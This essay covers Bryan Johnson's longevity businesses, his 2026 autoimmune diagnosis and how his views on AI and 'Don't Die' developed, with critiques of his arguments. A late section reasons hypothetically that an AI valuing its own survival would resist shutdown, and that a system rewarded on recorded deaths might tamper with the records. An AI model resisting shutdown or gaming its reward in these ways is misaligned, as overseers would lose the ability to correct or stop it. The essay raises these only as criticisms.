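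The new chief executive was Gyre Renwick, a former president of the mental-health company Modern Health who had also worked at Google Health and Lyft Healthcare. Johnson announced the appointment in late October, together with $60 million of investment from backers including Kim Kardashian, Paris Hilton and the Winklevoss twins. Some accounts date the appointment to July, but Johnson was still looking for a chief executive then. The Los Angeles Business Journal dates the announcement to early November, which must be too late, because Fitt Insider's *Bryan Johnson’s Blueprint Raises $60M* (2025) is dated 28 October.

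Johnson planned to use the money to add the missing measurements. According to Rehfeldt (2025) in *Bryan Johnson’s Longevity Startup Raises $60M, Attracts Big-Name Investors*, Blueprint would offer blood tests, prescriptions, weight-loss drugs and an AI health companion, and would tailor the programme to each customer's budget and medical history.

In June 2026 Johnson named his longevity company Immortals. Its concierge service, also called Immortals, provides personal medical care to a small number of members for $75,000 to $1 million a year. The cheapest membership costs nearly 19 times as much as the 2024 subscription.

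Accounts differ on how Blueprint and Immortals are now related. Mills describes them as two companies, with Blueprint selling consumer products and Immortals selling concierge care. Bettelheim and Owens, also writing for Axios that day, treat concierge care as part of Blueprint's growth, which Johnson compares to Amazon's expansion. Most likely, Immortals is now the name of both the overall company and its most expensive service, while Blueprint remains the consumer brand. Johnson calls the businesses successful, but their finances are not public.

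### Don't Die

Johnson had meanwhile turned the aim of the regimen into a slogan, "Don't Die", and on 10 February 2024 he gathered hundreds of people in New York for a summit of that name. He later presented Don't Die as a religion and as a goal for AI, but at this stage most attention was on his daily routine.

In January 2025 Netflix released *Don't Die: The Man Who Wants to Live Forever*, a documentary about Johnson's regimen and his reasons for following it. In the film, his longevity consultant Oliver Zolman calls the protocol "pretty safe so far", according to Fortune (2025). That November Johnson spoke about reversing ageing at a Make America Healthy Again summit, on a panel hosted by Jim O'Neill, then the US deputy health secretary. By October 2026 he had 8 million social media followers.

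Johnson calls his online presence "performance art". He says nobody pays attention to a plain scientific discussion of living longer, so he posts about subjects such as his night-time erections, which he also tracks as a sign of health. This has clearly worked as publicity, but it makes some of his statements hard to interpret. In July 2026 he posted that he wondered whether he had taken "this whole longevity thing too far". TechSpot treated the post as a sign of possible burnout, but by October he was promoting Don't Die as energetically as before.

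Johnson has been much less open about his companies. In March 2025 The New York Times reported that he had used confidentiality agreements to control his public image and that of his businesses, and that some workers had joined together to challenge the agreements. In his defence, Johnson said that his staff openly discuss his nudity and sexual health at work, and that new hires should know this before they start: "we disclose this upfront, in writing, so there are no surprises."

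That is a good reason to warn people before they join, but it does not explain why they should have to stay quiet after they leave. The agreements also make Blueprint harder to assess, because insiders may not be free to describe the experiment.

### The 2026 diagnosis

On 30 June 2026 Johnson announced that he had autoimmune gastritis, which his doctors had diagnosed in May. In this disease the immune system attacks the stomach cells that make acid. The stomach lining gradually thins, and vitamin B12 becomes harder to absorb. Doctors can manage the condition but cannot cure it, and it raises the long-term risk of stomach cancer.

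For years Johnson's tests had shown low ferritin, a protein that stores iron, and his team could not explain it. A colonoscopy found no cancer or hidden bleeding. Doctors then examined his stomach with a camera and took tissue samples, which showed the disease at an early stage (Landymore, 2026, *Bryan Johnson Spent Tens of Millions Trying Not to Die*). The regular testing picked up a warning sign, but finding the cause took years and a more traditional examination. Hariharan said that tracking one person "can't warn you about the thing it's never seen before".

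No evidence shows that the regimen caused the illness. Johnson rejects the idea and blames the sugar he ate as a child and the stress of his twenties. Ingrid Yang, a hospital physician writing in Outside, also doubts his explanation. Doctors had diagnosed Johnson with autoimmune thyroid disease at 21, more than 20 years before Blueprint, and the two conditions often occur together. Yang cites a study of 319 people with autoimmune gastritis in which just over half also had a thyroid disorder, usually an autoimmune one.

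This makes it likely that Johnson was susceptible long before he began the regimen. Something he took later could still have affected the course of the disease, and Yang leaves that question open. Emeka Okeke, an immunologist at Northeastern, said that genes and the environment both affect a person's risk of autoimmune disease, but that the cause of most such diseases is unknown.

Johnson said he would try to cure himself and publish what he learned. By October he was also trying to "carbon date" his autoimmune conditions, or work out when they began, to answer critics who suspect that his treatments harmed him. If he has blood stored from before 2021, it would help, because the antibodies associated with autoimmune gastritis can appear years before the symptoms.

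## How Johnson's argument about AI changed, 2016 to 2026

### Improving people to keep up with AI

Johnson started Kernel because he thought people would need better minds in a world of advanced AI. In an October 2016 essay for TechCrunch, he argued that AI was advancing fast while hardly anyone was trying to improve human intelligence, and that the two ought to develop together. According to IOL's *Putting computer in brain no longer science fiction*, he had kept returning to human and artificial intelligence while investing in start-ups through OS Fund.

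Johnson gave a much longer version two years later in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with 23 people about AI, most of them researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. He asked Ford to picture a graph on which the line for AI climbs, though nobody knows how steeply. The line for humans is almost flat, he argued, because people have the same tendencies and make the same mistakes as they did thousands of years ago. He concluded that enhancement was necessary because "if humans do not enhance themselves, we will go extinct."

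Johnson did not expect AI to cause human extinction. He said it was "just silly" to treat AI as the biggest threat, because people had always been the biggest threat to themselves and already had the weapons to destroy themselves. He called AI "the best thing since sliced bread". He was impressed by AlphaGo, a program that had found brilliant Go moves human masters had missed for thousands of years. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had found this frightening, but Johnson thought people badly needed a machine that could show them what they were unable to imagine.

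Ford objected on practical grounds that a cleverer worker would still lose a routine job to a specialised machine, and that rich people would get the best brain devices first. Johnson replied that he wanted to enhance everybody at the same time, and accepted that this would make the technology harder to develop. But he expected people to use any new tool for money, status and advantage over others, as they had used social media, until enhancement made them better. His plan therefore relied on unenhanced people, with these faults, to share out the enhancements fairly.

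Ford also asked whether smarter humans could better control a superintelligence. Johnson praised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for thoughtful work on AI risk, accused Elon Musk of fear-mongering and called for more humility. He did not answer the question, though it was the most important one for his plan. If a small improvement in human intelligence did not let people control AI, the gap on his graph would remain dangerous.

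In 2018, Johnson predicted that brain interfaces would be as common as smartphones by 2033. So far, Kernel's customers have mainly been researchers and clinics.

### The four principles

By July 2023 Johnson's priorities had changed. Thompson Payton (2023), in *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*, reported the four principles he presented at a Fortune conference. The first three were that people should not die, kill one another or ruin the planet, and the fourth was "Don't underestimate aligning with AI". "Nothing else matters," he said. Brain enhancement was not on the list. Johnson had handed over Kernel earlier that year, and its helmet could not enhance intelligence. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and he later compared its launch to the first atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' first flight. These events probably explain much of the change, although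 his view of human nature stayed the same.

"Aligning with AI" could mean AI alignment in the researchers' sense or people adapting themselves to AI, and Johnson seems to want both. He was still very hopeful about what AI would discover. He said ideas as important as germ theory or special relativity used to arrive every couple of centuries, and he expected AI to produce them much faster.

### The later argument, step by step

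Johnson's argument begins with the arrival of superintelligence. He told the journalist Bari Weiss, in The Free Press's *How Not to Die in 2025*, that people would remember two events from the early 21st century: "We gave birth to superintelligence, and we figured out how to not die."

He also argues that nobody can predict what superintelligence will do. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Bryan Johnson on AI future*, he called the future "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to learn how it turns out is to let it happen. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where Jupiter will be in 100 years, and a farmer in 1400 could be fairly sure that his grandchildren would be farmers. Johnson thinks people can no longer foresee even the next year, so they have no good reason for either optimism or pessimism about AI.

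This goes too far. People can make rough judgements about AI, just as they can say that a day in London next January will probably be colder than one in July, even though they can't forecast that day's weather. Johnson makes such judgements himself. In May 2026 he predicted that medicine could stop ageing by 2039, according to CEOInterviews. A more defensible version of his argument is that survival keeps options open, so people who don't know which future is coming should at least avoid mistakes they can't undo.

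Johnson next argues that humans are badly prepared, because they act self-destructively and share no goal. He points to nuclear weapons, biological warfare and climate change. In 2018 he had considered the books of Hans Rosling and Steven Pinker, which use long-run data to argue that the world is getting better. He replied that past progress guarantees nothing, because humanity has never had such powerful tools. His reply is fair and applies to AI at least as well as to weapons.

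He then claims that AI will reflect what its makers value. If humanity cannot agree on what it wants, it has no common goal to give its machines. The claim is partly true, since developers choose the examples and rewards that shape an AI system. But a system can also learn to pursue something its developers never wanted, even if their values are good.

Johnson looks for a goal that everyone already has and settles on survival. In remarks quoted by Christianity Today, he said the one thing people share is that "nobody wants to die right now". His 2023 book, *Don't Die: Dialogues*, makes a similar case for the fountain of youth as a goal: "We understand it. We can define it." He concludes that humanity should put survival first and build AI that preserves life.

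Johnson has a modest version of this goal and a grand one. In the remarks quoted by Christianity Today, he said he was not arguing for immortality or utopia. But when Weiss asked whether he thought he was going to die, he said no. Wisdom of Crowds' *We shall be as gods* quotes his five levels of ambition, which begin with starting a company and end with "don't die" and "become god". Nearly everyone would agree that they don't want to die today, but far fewer would agree that continued existence is more important than anything else. Many people have knowingly risked their lives for their children, country or faith.

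### Why he tells people to go to bed early

A reporter for the longevity news site Lifespan.io asked Johnson why his advice comes down to exercise, diet and sleep when he talks about preparing humanity for AI. Johnson answered that most people feel powerless over AI and climate change but control their own habits. Someone who starts eating well, he said, may then ask why the school is feeding their child pizza, and later come to care about pollution and politics. He says his own outlook changed this way.

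This could happen to some people, but Johnson offered no evidence beyond his own experience. Many people look after their health without taking an interest in AI policy.

The reporter then stayed for one of Johnson's "Don't Die" dinners, described in *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn’t Die*. About 30 guests drank shots of his olive oil and ate his nut pudding. Johnson asked what his son, a college student, should study now that AI was changing everything, and nobody had a good answer. He wants people to hold a million of these dinners around the world and has written a 35-page guide for hosts. He recommends Don't Die as a goal because everyone already understands it, but he said that he had never got anyone to understand it without a two-hour conversation.

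At the dinner Johnson also asked whether the guests would let an algorithm make their decisions if it guaranteed them the best physical, mental and spiritual health. Some objected that an algorithm could not know their needs better than they did. Others called it a trick question, because nobody could be unhappy with a machine that was certain to make them happy.

The question came from his own regimen. He treats following its rules as a small model of how a society could work with AI, in which people agree on a goal, a system with more knowledge than they have works out how to reach it, and they accept its decisions. "I'm willing to yield control to an algorithm that proves to be superior," he told Thought Economics. He thinks trusting algorithms would free up enough time and energy to have an effect comparable to the discovery of fire.

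The model leaves out the hardest part of the AI problem. Johnson chose his own goal, hired the people who write the rules, and can stop whenever he likes, as he did with rapamycin. In his dinner question, he also promises that the algorithm will work. Alignment researchers are trying to find out how to justify that promise for a system more intelligent than its makers.

### The religion and Gary Marcus's objection

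In 2025 Johnson told MIT Technology Review that he was turning Don't Die into a religion. According to Religion Watch's *On/File*, it would treat the human body as central and be compatible with existing faiths. Members would meet in something like a support group, with opening rituals and mantras, and would apologise to their bodies for harming them.

Johnson has said that concern about AI drives the whole project. He gave a similar explanation when Weiss mentioned longevity scientists who call his experiment unscientific. He said they had misunderstood him, because he was trying to "solve for human existence" and had no interest in publishing a paper in *Nature*. He has also suggested giving communities of AIs values that would let them resolve conflicts without deaths.

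He told Weiss that most religions already sell a version of Don't Die, but had to make up stories because the real thing was impossible. Mind Matters' *Podcast Guest Claims He Won’t Die, Says We’re Creating God With AI* (2025) criticised the interview and took him to mean that religion is just a way to ward off the fear of death. Cleave's *‘Biohacker’ Bryan Johnson* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was placing himself in the "same lineage" as Jesus, the Buddha and Mohammed. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier promise that the new religion would be decentralised and less focused on its founder than other religions are.

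Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also appears in Ford's book, thought the Technology Review interview was terrible. He complained in *Technology Review jumps the shark* that the interview didn't discuss how a religion would defend anyone against a dangerous superintelligence. He added that a man who had given himself over to an algorithm was a poor choice to lead the resistance to AI.

The first complaint is the serious one. A popular movement can have some effect on technology, because its members can vote, lobby, refuse to work for a company or boycott its products. But they need to know what to ask for. They cannot tell from the slogan "Build AI that preserves life" whether to support a pause in AI development, compulsory safety tests or something else, and the company they are protesting could easily adopt the same slogan.

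### What agreement on survival would leave open

Johnson's four principles do not settle how to weigh survival against freedom. If an AI calculated that banning motorcycles would save thousands of lives a year, two people who both cared about survival could still disagree about the ban because one gave more weight to freedom. Johnson's 2018 interview suggests he might side with survival. Ford asked whether a person could accept an enhancement to intelligence but refuse one to morality, and Johnson replied that the question assumed people had "the luxury to decide". He said ethics would still matter, but that people had to balance it against the danger of extinction.

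The principles can also conflict with one another. Gasda (2026), a playwright who has corresponded with Johnson, calls the outlook "Johnson's Wager", the belief that there is no downside to seeing how far life can go. Gasda objects that the planet could not support a world with births and no deaths, and that longer lives would include longer-lived autocrats.

Johnson applies the goal to AI as well as to people, which creates a safety problem. An AI that puts its own continued existence first has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. If shutting down a dangerous system counts as a death, his proposed rule against deaths would protect the system. If it doesn't, he needs to explain whose survival comes first.

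Even with a perfectly clear goal, developers would have to turn it into something a computer can score. If they reward a system for reducing the number of recorded deaths, it could improve its score by helping doctors, but also by interfering with the records or keeping everybody indoors. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, described alignment in Ford's book as "just a technical problem" about how systems learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) and what those rewards measure (objective functions). The problem may be harder than "just" implies, and Johnson does not address it in his argument.

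Religious opposition also makes survival a less universal goal than Johnson suggests. On 13 November 2026, at a university in Chiclayo, Peru, Pope Leo XIV warned against "a privilege reserved for millionaires seeking immortality" (Hale, *Pope Leo XIV Takes On Silicon Valley’s Immortality Dream in Chiclayo*, 2026). He also said that "a limitation is not a manufacturing defect" but a condition of human greatness (Stevenson, *Pope Leo slams trans, posthumanist ideology, urges followers to embrace life*, 2026).

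Johnson could answer the warning about millionaires by making treatments cheap. His advice about sleep is free, but only rich people can afford his concierge service. The point about limits is harder to answer because it would apply even if everyone could live forever for free.

### His position in late 2026

In 2018, Johnson called AI the best thing that could ever happen to humanity. He was more cautious in an October 2026 interview, saying "I personally don't think any human knows enough" to tell whether "utopia, dystopia or extinction" lies ahead (Mills, 2026, *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*).

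He still has great hopes for AI in medicine. He thinks that if he lives another 30 years, AI could cure his autoimmune disease, slow or reverse his ageing, or both. His regimen could therefore be worthwhile even if it adds only a few years to his life, because those years might keep him alive until better treatments arrive. But the argument depends on AI producing those treatments in time. When Weiss asked him for evidence that not dying was within reach, he replied that everything people have achieved once seemed improbable. This is weak evidence, because many things that never happened also seemed improbable.

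Johnson is also training AI agents on his brain and personality. If his body fails, he is open to continuing in another form, including as an agent, though he would strongly prefer to go on as he is.

Mills asked Johnson whether he was comfortable with a few AI chief executives deciding the fate of the world. Johnson, who is in group chats with some of them, replied that nobody could ever have been comfortable with humans in charge, because "we wing it" and act at the last moment, but that humanity was resilient and might "pull this one off". His reply was consistent with his low opinion of human planning, but he did not address who should have power over AI.

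In the same interview he said, "I would never trust my health to an AI," explaining that current systems are "brilliant and dumb" and often make stupid mistakes. This seems to contradict his years of promoting obedience to an algorithm. In the Technology Review interview, in a passage Marcus quotes, he had said it was in his best interest to let an algorithm tell him what to eat and when to sleep, because it would do a better job of making him happy.

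The two positions can be reconciled. Johnson's health algorithm is mostly a set of rules that his medical team chose and can change, while a chatbot's advice may not have been vetted that way. He also promised to give up control only to an algorithm that had proved superior, and he evidently thinks today's AI has not.

However, his caution changes what the model implies for society. Johnson has collected more data about his body than he thinks any human can understand, so he needs AI to find the patterns, and he needs people to decide what to do about them. His doctors can test a suggestion without understanding all the data. They can have him try a pill for a month and stop it if his blood tests get worse. A government could test a limited AI system similarly, but it might not be able to withdraw a superintelligence after a bad result.
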